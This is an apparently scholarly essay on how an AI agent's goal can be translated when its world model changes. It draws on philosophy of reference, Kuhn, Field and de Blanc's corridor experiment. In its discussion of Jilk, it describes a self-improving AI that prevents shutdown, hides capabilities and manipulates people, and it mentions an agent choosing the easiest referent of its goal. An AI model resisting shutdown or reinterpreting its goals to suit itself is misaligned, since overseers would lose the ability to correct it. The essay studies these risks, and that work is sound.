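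### Phlogiston and echidnas

Some words never referred to anything. The chemists who introduced "phlogiston" were watching things burn, so they were in causal contact with something. A purely causal theory of reference therefore seems to imply that the word refers to whatever was really responsible for the burning, presumably oxygen.

This could be disastrous for a goal. The phlogiston chemists thought air full of phlogiston could not support breathing. Suppose they had built an agent to keep phlogiston out of the air in a sickroom. If the agent later learned modern chemistry and decided that "phlogiston" had always referred to oxygen, it would start removing the oxygen.

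Many philosophers therefore hold a hybrid view, on which a dubbing succeeds only if the speaker also associates a true description with the thing. Nothing fits the chemists' description of phlogiston, so the word refers to nothing. The agent then doesn't suffocate the patients, but it has nothing to do, although they still need good air. The chemists would have wanted the agent to open a window. Neither account of what "phlogiston" refers to gives that result, because the result depends on why the chemists wanted the phlogiston removed.

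A second difficulty affects words that do refer. Reinikainen quotes its classic statement, in which the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny imagine someone using a sample animal to introduce a word. The animal is an echidna, but also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and nothing in the causal contact seems to determine which of these kinds the speaker was naming. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", because the speaker names the animal *qua* (as) a member of one kind and not the others. A designer who shows an AI a tray of diamonds has the same problem, because the samples are also crystals, pieces of carbon and expensive gifts.

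On the hybrid view, a description narrows the options here as well. Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, propose that speakers pick out a set of observable properties and conjecture that some underlying property helps to cause all of them. The word then refers to whatever has that property. Reinikainen objects that hybrid views only move the problem back a step. If naming cats requires the description "that species of animal", then "animal" must already refer to something, and it presumably needed a description of its own. Children also learn "dog" before "animal".

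His alternative relies on causal structure in the world. Some of a thing's properties explain many of its others. The molecular structure of water explains its boiling and freezing points, and being a cat, with a cat's genes and ancestry, explains why an animal has whiskers and hunts. Having whiskers does not explain why it is a cat, and being a mammal explains too little about it. So "cat" refers to cats, whether or not the person who introduced the word had any description in mind.

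This rule is attractive because an agent can apply it in whatever ontology it currently holds, but on its own it may pick out kinds that are too narrow. If the only sample is a Siamese, the rule may pick out Siamese rather than cats in general, because being a Siamese explains the animal's pale coat as well as its whiskers. Samples of several breeds would help, and a machine learning engineer would choose training data the same way. A more serious limit is that many things people want done don't involve natural kinds. For example, no hidden structure explains what comfortable rooms or fair trials have in common.

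Another proposal, from Iikawa and Sasaki's *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, is that relevant future theorists help determine what a present word refers to. This may be reasonable for human science, where future theorists have no particular stake in what "echidna" meant. It would be risky for AI goals, because the future theorist might be the agent itself, which could choose whichever referent was easiest to produce.

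### Alien content

Davidson's method applies only to creatures with beliefs and desires, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that AI systems always meet this condition. They imagine a community where people have begun dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system everything from medical records to weather reports, and it identifies a crucial factor. Its examples of the factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be a known disease, but it may also be something that no human language has a word or even a long description for. In a more extreme case, an AI that makes maps keeps redesigning its methods until people can no longer recognise the results as maps.

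Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why radical translation, the method of interpreting a language from scratch by observing its speakers, might fail for some AIs. The first is that none of people's categories may match the AI's. This is close to Davidson's position, since he accepted that individual predicates could lack a match. The researchers and the data-mining system still deal with the same patients and birds, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn the new category from examples. The second reason, illustrated by the map-maker, is that people and the AI may not even share logical categories such as names and predicates. This is a better challenge to Davidson.

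The second reason, which Cappelen and Dever consider more important, is that the method might not apply to an AI at all. They wrote that familiar AI systems have "nothing like desires" and states that are only analogous to beliefs. They appear to have changed their minds since. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), their later work holds that ChatGPT "can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things". The objection was never strong against de Blanc's agent, because an agent that chooses its actions by a utility function has something that plays the role of desire.

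That agent also has an easier task than a human trying to understand an alien, because it is interpreting its own earlier model. It can keep a copy of that model and the observations it once described in the old terms.

Bridging is one of two ways Cappelen and Dever suggest for understanding alien content when translation fails. It means finding a content that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so neither exactly translates the other. But someone who treats the first as the second will understand most of what is going on. A translation map needs only a correspondence of this kind, provided that it preserves what made the old states valuable.

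The other is to acquire the alien content, and they warn against the shortcut of stipulating that "gloobish" means whatever the AI has detected when its red light flashes. Someone could equally stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, without learning anything about the anger of Achilles. Designers meet the same limit if they define a goal as "whatever we meant by diamond". The definition will still apply after any revolution in physics, but the agent will have to find out what they meant.

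### Could a capable agent be wholly alien?

Even if a wholly alien ontology is possible, an AI that had one might not be able to do very much. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) argues that an unstoppable intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build increasingly intelligent successors, requires something similar to the human ability to connect words with rich, overlapping concepts drawn from experience.

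One reason is that each system in the series has to design the next without human help. Most human knowledge is in words, diagrams and tools, and a system without comparable concepts could not use it. To use equations that contain the speed of light, for example, the system needs to know what light is, recognise the instruments that measure it and distinguish physics papers from poems. Otherwise it would have to rediscover much of science by experiment, which takes time however fast the system thinks.

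Each system must also prevent people from switching it off, so it has to predict what they want and how they might attack. If its model of them were crude, people would exploit the flaws. Jilk mentions the Allies in the Second World War, who carefully hid that they had broken the Enigma code.

Jilk's argument is a practical counterpart to Davidson's, though Jilk cites neither Davidson nor Kuhn. In online debates about AI, people also make the argument in terms of incommensurability. They say an agent that could not understand what people want could not understand what people have discovered either, so it would take a long time to become dangerous. Developers have since built their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, which supports the view that human knowledge is too useful to do without.

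Jilk concedes that there might be a shortcut to the necessary knowledge that bypasses human concepts, although a system that took it would know little about people and might be easy to stop. Jilk also concedes that a system might treat its human-like concepts as a "mere instrumental module", consulting them when useful and doing the rest of its thinking another way.

The second concession matters more for goals. A successful con artist understands what victims love and fear, and uses that understanding against them. An AI that could manipulate people would likewise need some representation of human values, but only as facts about how people behave. If its designers had stated its goal in ordinary human terms, it would have what it needs to translate that goal into its own ontology. But the argument doesn't imply that it would use that representation to decide what to pursue.

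A predictive concept may also be too coarse to specify a goal. To predict how people will use the word "harm", an agent only has to be right about the cases they actually talk about. It might correctly predict that people would disagree about whether deleting one of two identical copies of a simulated person is harmful, but that prediction doesn't assign a value to the outcome.

Finally, the agent may need human concepts only while there is still human science to learn and while people can still switch it off. After that, an agent that had kept them only because they were useful would have much less reason to keep them.

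## The case that most of a goal carries over and part of it does not

Most changes of theory leave the meanings of most words unchanged. Copernicus's followers had to rethink "planet" and "star", but they could go on using "night", "bright" and "Mars" much as before. Kuhn's later account of incommensurability starts from this fact. It suggests that when an agent replaces its ontology, its old goal may still apply clearly in nearly all cases and fail in only a few.

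### Kinds that may not overlap

*The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) limits incommensurability to kind terms, the words that sort things into kinds. In English these are roughly the nouns that can take "a" or "an", either alone ("a dog") or in a phrase ("a gold ring"). Kuhn held that two kinds, such as dogs and cats, cannot share members unless one is a species of the other, as dogs are of animals. He called this the no-overlap principle. People who met a creature that was both a dog and a cat would have to redraw that part of their classification rather than just add a word. Kuhn thought the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, was a realistic case.

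Ptolemy's and Copernicus's kinds of planet share five members, and each includes something the other lacks. An astronomer who added Ptolemy's kind to the Copernican vocabulary would therefore break the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this taxonomic incommensurability, a failure of translation that occurs only where two taxonomies cut across each other. The overlap causes trouble because people base their expectations on kinds. Someone who believed Mars belonged to both kinds would expect it to circle both the earth and the sun.

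Kuhn borrowed a more everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. French has no single word for all and only the things that English speakers call mats. It has "tapis", "paillasson" and "carpette", and on any particular occasion one of them can be used to report that the cat sat on the mat. But no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one.

This is less of an obstacle for a goal than for a sentence, because a translation map φ translates one state at a time. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping the cat on a mat and then adopts the French classification. It can mark each French state in which an English speaker would say the cat is on a mat, without needing a French word that covers them all.

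The agent has to understand both classifications to draw up such a map, and Kuhn thought people could do this. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he says that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything expressible in another. They do this by learning the other language as a child would, which makes them bilingual but not necessarily able to translate. Kuhn used "translation" to mean a nearly mechanical process of following a manual that lists which string of words may replace another in a given context without changing the truth of what is said.

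A translation map looks rather like one of these manuals, but it should be easier to produce, since it has to supply only values and not synonyms. Kuhn also allowed people to add old terms to a new vocabulary if they kept the old terms separate and reserved them for special purposes, such as writing history. Scoring outcomes could be another such purpose. The old kinds are no longer good for making predictions, but an agent can use its new kinds for that.

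Fluency in the old language can't supply an answer that the language never contained. Ptolemaic astronomers recognised a planet by its wandering against the stars, and they knew of seven. Neptune wanders but is not one of the seven. Because it is too faint to see without a telescope, they never had to decide whether wandering mattered more than being one of the seven, so a historian who had mastered their language would not know either.

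The example of water shows that a goal can carry over almost completely. Kuhn points out that for chemists in 1750 water was essentially liquid, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam, which poses a difficulty for the causal theory of reference. An agent built in 1750 to keep a tank full of water should not be satisfied with a block of ice. It can avoid this mistake by reading "water" as "liquid H₂O", which is definable in modern chemistry. The translation fails only in unusual conditions, such as at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

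Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, thinks Kuhn need not have given up on translation even for the difficult terms. In 1970 Kuhn recommended translation as a remedy for failures of communication between scientists, and he only later treated untranslatability as the mark of incommensurability. Kindi proposes instead that bilinguals solve each translation problem in its particular circumstances. The model is Wittgenstein's remark about replacing a joke in one language with a joke in another, which people manage to do without a systematic method.

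Translating a goal into a new ontology is much like translating a joke. The translator knows that a joke is supposed to be funny, so a replacement can succeed even if it shares hardly a word with the original. But a translator handles one joke at a time and can ask a friend whether it works, while an agent needs a value for every state it might bring about, including states nobody has discussed.

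### A probe to every planet

Neither Kuhn nor Kindi applies any of this to goals, but the planet example is easy to extend to them. Suppose programmers who accept Ptolemy's astronomy build an agent to send a probe to every planet, and the agent then accepts Copernicus's.

It could keep the old list of seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Or it could keep the role the concept played. In Ptolemy's system the planets were the bodies that circled the centre. The Sun is now at the centre, so the planets would be Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

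*Moons Are Planets* (2021) argues that scientists of the Copernican Revolution counted both the bodies circling the Sun and their moons as planets, because they shared geological characteristics. On this account, the idea that a moon is not a planet came from the wider public about two centuries later. Philosophers usually say instead that the Moon stopped being a planet when Copernicus's theory was accepted.

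| Body | Keep the old list | Keep the role | Count moons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet | planet |
| Earth | no | planet | planet |
| Moon | planet | no | planet |
| Sun | planet | no | no |

Most of the goal carries over. Five destinations count as planets on all of these readings, so if the agent's utility is the number of planets its probes reach, a mission to Mars and Jupiter is always better than a mission to Mars alone. The readings differ on the Sun, the Moon, the Earth and any satellites of other planets that the agent discovers.

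The dispute matters more when the agent's budget is small. An agent with plenty of probes can satisfy both of the first two readings by visiting the Sun, the Moon and the undisputed five, since its probes are already on Earth. If it can afford only five missions and sends them to the undisputed five, it has finished under the reading that keeps the role, but under the reading that keeps the list it has left out the Sun, the hardest of the seven to reach, and the Moon.

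Kuhn's own remarks support both sides. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he observes that a convert to Copernicus says, "I once took the moon to be" a planet, "but I was mistaken", rather than claiming to have once seen a planet and now to see a satellite. That fits a change of belief, in which case the agent would cancel the lunar mission. By 1990, though, Kuhn was saying that the two astronomies do not simply differ about the facts. The programmers' reasons are better evidence than either remark. If they wanted a closer look at the lights they had watched all their lives, the agent should keep the lunar mission.

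The agent has to make its reading of neighbouring terms consistent with its decision about "planet". Suppose it must also send a radio message to every star. In the old taxonomy the Sun is a planet and gets a probe, and in the new one it is a star and gets a message. An agent that read "planet" in the new way and "star" in the old way would send the Sun nothing. This is why Kuhn insisted that words usually have meanings only through their associations with other words, so that a change in one normally brings changes in the rest. An agent that translated its goal word by word, picking the most plausible modern equivalent each time, could easily produce an instruction that makes sense in neither taxonomy.

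### Words that refer partly to two things

The two readings of "planet" come from asking what the old word referred to. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that for some words this question has no single answer, but that those words were still useful.

Field's simplest example is in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, so people who called one thing heavier than another could have been comparing either. Mass and weight correlate almost perfectly at the earth's surface, so little in how people used the word could have settled which they meant. It seems wrong to say that "heavier than" referred to nothing, because then nobody before Newton said anything true by calling a cow heavier than a hen. Field concludes that "heavier than" "sort of stood for" both relations and determinately stood for neither.

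Some comparisons still have a definite answer. If A has both more mass and more weight than B, then A is heavier than B in the old sense. But if A is a 3-kilogram block on the Moon and B is a 1-kilogram block on Earth, then A has more mass but only about half the weight, and there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense.

Einstein's theory later split "mass", as Newton's had split "heavier", into two quantities that a Newtonian might have been talking about. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the mass a body has when it is standing still, and relativistic mass increases with the body's speed. Newtonians believed that a body's mass is the same whoever measures it, which is true of rest mass. They also believed that mass times velocity gives momentum, which is true of relativistic mass. No quantity in relativity has both properties. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of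 Philosophy, Field argued in 1973 that Newtonian "mass" therefore partially refers to each quantity, a relation called partial denotation.

On this view, an old statement is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise has no definite truth value. So Newton was right that the Sun has more mass than the Earth. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed a similar rule, on which a vague sentence is true if it is true under every way of making it completely precise.

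In 1978 Philip Kitcher offered a different treatment for a term that seems to have referred to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He thought air could absorb only so much phlogiston, so he concluded that this gas was air with the phlogiston removed and named it "dephlogisticated air". Taken literally, the name applies to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. But Priestley also breathed the gas and enjoyed it, and the gas he breathed was surely oxygen.

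On Kitcher's account, what "dephlogisticated air" refers to depends on what prompted its use. If Priestley was talking about the gas in his jar, the phrase referred to oxygen, but if he was talking about whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, it referred to nothing. Kitcher (1982) uses genes as the main example to develop the general idea of a term's reference potential, the set of ways speakers in a community fix what the term refers to.

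An agent could translate the instructions in which an old term refers to something real and leave the others untranslated. "Give the patient dephlogisticated air" would become an order for oxygen, while "find out how much phlogiston the patient's room has lost" would have no translation. Critics doubt that anyone can sort the successful uses of a term from the failed ones. Priestley would hardly have noticed a difference, because he believed that the gas he called dephlogisticated air was air without phlogiston. Sorting is harder with goals, because an instruction may be years old, with nobody available to explain what prompted it.

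Kuhn replied that Kitcher had shown how to interpret an old theory, not how to translate it, and that a translation has to preserve more than reference. A translation of Priestley that used "oxygen" in one line and left a blank in the next would hide that he had a single idea in mind. That matters to a historian, but not to a nurse who needs to know which cylinder to fetch.

Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, accepts that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring, but thinks reference is the wrong thing to worry about. He points out that the theory also got some causal structure right. For example, its chemists correctly treated burning and rusting as the same sort of process. An agent told to stop phlogiston escaping from an iron bridge could therefore keep painting the bridge to prevent rust, whatever "phlogiston" referred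 to.

### A ranking with gaps

Field's rule is about truth, but it extends naturally to goals. Call a reading admissible if it fits the old use of a term about as well as any other does, and let each admissible reading supply its own map φ. Then option a is definitely better than option b if

U(φ(a)) > U(φ(b)) for every admissible φ.

If some readings favour a and others favour b, neither option is definitely better. The result is a partial ranking, which orders many pairs of options and leaves others unordered.

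Suppose an agent learned Newtonian physics and has the goal of having as much mass as possible. It then learns relativity, in which a body with rest mass m₀ that moves at speed v relative to the agent has the relativistic mass

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the earth around the Sun, the two masses differ by 5 parts in a billion, which for a one-kilogram body is 5 micrograms. No Newtonian merchant or engineer could have had a reason to care.

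At 0.6c the square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. Now let the agent choose among three bodies:

| Body | Rest mass (kg) | Relativistic mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1.00 kg, at rest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: 0.90 kg, moving at 0.6c | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| C: 1.20 kg, at rest | 1.20 | 1.20 |

A has more rest mass than B but less relativistic mass, so neither is definitely better. C has more mass than B on both readings, so it is definitely better, which shows that a comparison can be settled even when one body is moving at more than half the speed of light. The two readings disagree about whether a stationary body is better than B only if its mass is between 0.90 and 1.125 kilograms.

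The gaps are not ties. If A and B were equally good, adding 50 grams to A would make it better than B. But a stationary body of 1.05 kilograms is still within the disputed range, so it is definitely better than A but still not comparable with B. The choice between careers discussed in the literature on incommensurable values has the same structure. Here, though, the gap arises because an old word covered two quantities, and it need not involve a conflict between values.

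Averaging the readings to fill the gaps would make sense if there were a fact about what "mass" meant that the agent didn't know. Timothy Williamson and other defenders of the epistemic theory of vagueness think that such facts exist, so they would presumably say that pre-Newtonian talk of heaviness was determinately about mass or determinately about weight, and that nobody can find out which. Field calls this position "beyond belief". If he is right, there is no fact about whether "mass" meant rest mass, so there is nothing to assign a probability to.

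The arithmetic shows what depends on this. If the agent gives rest mass a weight of p and relativistic mass a weight of 1 − p, then B scores

0.90p + 1.125(1 − p) = 1.125 − 0.225p,

which is greater than A's 1.00 whenever p is below 5/9. An agent that split the weight evenly would choose B, and one that leaned slightly towards rest mass would choose A. Old Newtonian usage offers no evidence fine enough to tell 0.50 from 0.56. The weights could still express somebody's judgement about what the goal was for, but then that judgement would be doing the work.

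Some indeterminacy makes no difference to a goal. Field takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which an isolated community invents complex numbers and writes the two square roots of −1 as "/" and "\". Nobody can say which of them is our i. But i and −i are so symmetrical that swapping them throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth unchanged. The choice of translation is therefore arbitrary, and a purely mathematical goal stated with "/" would rank everything the same way on either one. The two readings of "mass" are not symmetrical in this way, so the agent can do well by one and badly by the other.

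The partial ranking also depends on which readings of "mass" the agent admits. Admitting weight would put many comparisons between objects on the earth and objects on the Moon in dispute as well, while admitting only rest mass would leave no gaps. Physicists might approve of admitting only rest mass, since many now regard relativistic mass as outdated. Einstein wrote in a letter that it was not proper to speak of a moving body as having such a mass, though Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, complains that a common English version of the letter is misleading. But physicists choose definitions that simplify their equations, and the programmers may have wanted the mass for a different purpose.

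An agent also cannot assume that it has found all the readings. Field notes that future physicists may draw distinctions that nobody can draw now, so terms that look determinate today may turn out not to be. "Heavier" turned out to have more than one reading in the seventeenth century, and "mass" did in the twentieth. An agent that upgrades its physics again may find new gaps in a ranking that had seemed complete.

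### When the old numbers are enough

Physicists usually say that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds. As v becomes small compared with c, the factor √(1 − v²/c²) approaches 1, the two masses become nearly equal, and the equations approach Newton's. This seems to preserve the old goal for ordinary purposes.

Kuhn denied that the low-speed limit of relativity recovers Newton's concept of mass. In a passage quoted in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017), he says that the symbols in the low-speed equations still stand for Einstein's mass. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy. At low speeds both can be measured the same way, but Kuhn insisted that they are still different concepts. Feyerabend went further, saying that any attempt to define the exact classical concepts in relativistic terms would falsely imply that light travels infinitely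 fast.

Norton traces the disagreement to different assumptions about what is available for words to refer to. If each coin in a bag weighs about 5 grams and the coins weigh 51 grams in total, there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. The possible answers are sparse, so a small error doesn't change the result. If they were as dense as the fractions, the slightest error would pick out a different one. Norton thinks the quantities in physics are sparse. Newton and Einstein both meant the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration, and there was no similar property that either could have meant instead. Kuhn and Feyerabend, who held that theories largely create what they describe, had to think of the possibilities as dense.

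This is a good answer for temperature, and for "earth", a word Kuhn said changed its meaning when Copernicus claimed that the earth moves. It is less convincing for mass, because relativity supplies two candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass, whose values diverge continuously as speed increases. Two candidates are hardly a dense set, but a second one is enough to make a goal ambiguous.

Most goals can be translated without settling the dispute. If a goal uses mass only as a number, and the readings give nearly the same number for every available option, it matters little which concept the number belongs to. Suppose two translations never differ by more than ε on any option the agent has. If one option beats another by more than 2ε on one translation, it also wins on the other, because the disagreement can shift each option's score by at most ε. An agent that picks the best option according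 to one translation loses at most 2ε as measured by the other. For one-kilogram bodies moving at up to 30 kilometres per second, with utility equal to mass, the loss is at most 10 micrograms, which is too little to matter to a grain dealer.

The choice between rest mass and relativistic mass does matter if the goal depends on a law that the old theory built into its concept of mass. Mass is always conserved in Newtonian physics, so an agent told never to destroy any mass could not disobey. In relativity, it can disobey if "mass" means rest mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, the rest masses of the pieces add up to about 0.1 per cent less than the rest masses of what went in, but the relativistic masses of everything that comes out, including radiation, add up to the original total. The agent may therefore run a nuclear power station if "mass" means relativistic mass, but not if it means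 rest mass. This is so even though the pieces of the nucleus move at only a few per cent of the speed of light, because the instruction concerns conservation, which the low-speed limit does not preserve for rest mass.

The numbers can also fail because the agent leaves the range in which they agree. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat ties the reference of a theory's terms to the range of conditions over which the theory is empirically accurate, and looks for referents only among things that can be specified within that range. This works well for Newtonian mass, provided that people use the word where Newton's theory is accurate. A historian interpreting Newton can easily meet that condition because Newton worked within that range, but an agent pursuing a goal has no such reason to stay there.

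### Small disagreements and strong optimisers

Kuhn noticed that differences in meaning can stay hidden for a long time. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* he imagines two groups of physics students. One group learns what mass is through Newton's second law and then discovers the law of gravity by observation. The other learns it through the law of gravity and then discovers the second law. Both groups apply the word to the same things and accept the same laws, so nobody can tell them apart as long as observations fit the theory. Then astronomers find that the Moon's orbit does not quite fit. The first group can consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, while the second group can consider changing the second law but not the law of gravity.

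Kuhn's students have to wait for an anomaly to turn up. An agent that is trying hard to maximise something will go looking for unusual situations, because unusual situations are where the highest scores tend to be. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are two admissible translations of its goal, and let d be the difference between them, so that for any state x

U₁(x) = U₂(x) + d(x).

If the agent picks the state with the highest U₁, it favours states where U₂ or d is high. In familiar states, d is too close to zero to affect the choice. As the agent gains power, it can reach more states, and if d is large in some of them, it will tend to pick those. The two translations agree about familiar states because people used the old concept in those states, which they did not choose for being the best possible.

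The agent that wants mass can act for a long time before it matters whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. Suppose it has an outside supply of energy and can use that energy only to collect more matter or to speed up the matter it already has. Accelerating one kilogram to 30 kilometres per second takes 450 million joules and adds 5 micrograms of relativistic mass. The same energy could lift about 160 kilograms of rock clear of the Moon's gravity. So the agent will collect rock under either reading for as long as there is rock within reach.

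Once the matter within easy reach has run out, the two agents behave very differently. The agent that maximizes relativistic mass will put all its energy into acceleration, because a kilogram of rest mass has a relativistic mass of about 7.1 kilograms at 0.99c and about 71 at 0.9999c, with no upper limit as the speed approaches c. Acceleration adds no rest mass, so an agent that maximizes rest mass would do better to use the energy to fetch rock from further away, however slowly it arrived.

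Not every goal has this problem. The agent with the probes wants a fixed number of missions, so once it has reached all the planets on every reading, it has nothing more to gain. A goal of keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees is similar, because no exotic state can score higher than an ordinary comfortable room. Even an unlimited goal is safe if the states that score highest on one reading also score highest on the others. An agent could also decline to act on disputed comparisons, though this would leave some choices unmade. The danger is greatest when a goal always rewards more of something and the old concept of that thing was never tested on large amounts or extreme conditions.

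Tests might not reveal the difference between the two mass-collecting agents. Programmers could watch them for years and see them do exactly the same things, as long as there was still rock on the Moon.

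## Translating a goal by matching the structure of two models

An agent can compare the admissible readings of an old term only after someone has found them. Programmers might find them for "mass", but could hardly do so for every term in a large world model. De Blanc therefore looked for a procedure to construct the translation map φ automatically, by comparing how the old and new models behave. Before anyone switched the agent on, the programmers would write a utility function for one simple ontology, and the procedure would extend it to every other ontology the agent might adopt.

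### Making each model simulate the other

The procedure works on finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends on the previous state and the action, and the probability of each reading depends only on the new state. De Blanc treats the possible actions and readings as fixed features of the agent's body, so the old and new models share them.

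Two kinds of matrix describe a model with n states:

- For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ, with n rows and n columns. Column j gives the probabilities of the next state if the agent does x in state j.
- There is one sensor matrix A, with a row for each possible reading and a column for each state. Column j gives the probabilities of the readings in state j.

De Blanc places three requirements on φ. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Second, if the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, φ should be an isomorphism, a relabelling that preserves every probability. Third, if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He concedes that the second requirement may seem pointless, because nobody needs to replace a model with a copy of itself. But he thinks the third clearly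 matters, because two models of the same reality should both resemble it and so resemble each other. That is a little optimistic, since Ptolemy and Copernicus modelled the same sky with quite different structures.

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, but it need not be a true inverse, so we call it ψ here. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x will do in the new model, the agent can translate a state of the new model into the old one with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, ψT₀ˣφ will be close to T₁ˣ, and the old model's predicted sensor readings, A₀φ, will be close to the new model's, A₁.

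"Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If p is the true distribution and q the approximation, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same. It grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the corresponding columns. The procedure then searches for the φ and ψ that minimise

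Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which leaves matrices of different sizes to compare. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

This sum does not include the utility function U, so the procedure selects φ only for its predictions. The agent then applies U to the result.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

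De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into a wall. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong.

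His program used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though better ones may exist elsewhere. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
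| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new model match the ends of the old one, and the new middle place is split almost evenly between the two old interior places. The translated goal has a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as it should.

The fit is poor when the agent steps right from the middle of the new corridor to new place 4. When the old model is used to simulate this step, φ first sends the middle to old place 2 with probability 0.503 or old place 3 with probability 0.496. The step right turns these into old places 3 and 4. ψ then sends old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715, and old place 4 to new place 5. The simulation therefore gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, which adds about 1.02 to the score. For a step right from the left end, the correct answer gets a probability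 of 0.715, which adds only 0.34.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the new corridor, but a state that starts in the middle returns there with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up at either of the neighbouring places, because a four-place model cannot represent five places separately.

The goal in this example is easy to translate because the sensors identify the right-hand end of the corridor in both models. De Blanc does not discuss the goal of standing at old place 3. Using the third row of the table, the translated goal would give new place 4 a value of 1 and new place 3 a value of 0.496. Old place 3 was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor these are two different places, and the procedure gives the higher value to the one second from the right.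 If the programmers had wanted the agent by a window three places from the left-hand door, it would stand in the wrong spot. The mistake could not be detected from the models, because neither contains a window.

A commenter in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The paper gives no reason, but the corridor example suggests a partial one. If the simulation took the place of p in the formula, the penalty would be infinite whenever the simulation gave any probability to a place that the agent could not really reach in that step. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable here, because a step left can end in only three places in the old corridor but in four in the new one. Every pair of maps would therefore have an infinite score, and the procedure could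 not rank them. The direction de Blanc uses allows the simulation to spread its probability too widely, as a crude model must. Other measures would also allow this, but might produce different maps.

De Blanc acknowledges that the computation is intractable for large ontologies, and that the procedure does not yet handle an agent whose sensors or motors are replaced, models that divide time into steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also questions the distinction between an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct and its uncertainty about which state the world is in. An alternative would be to give the agent a single large model, assign utilities to only some of the model's states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

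Another commenter in the same discussion thought it was too early to look for algorithms while so many philosophical problems about changing ontologies remained unsolved. One of those problems predates the paper and affects any procedure of this kind.

### Quine's rabbit

Feyerabend worried that an old concept might have no translation, while the American philosopher W. V. Quine worried that there are always too many. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting when the speaker agrees.

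Even if all the tests succeed, the speaker's word may apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in rabbits' lives, rather than to rabbits. A rabbit part and a rabbit stage are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker would agree in exactly the same situations. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the words the linguist takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then a speaker who is talking about parts would also say yes.

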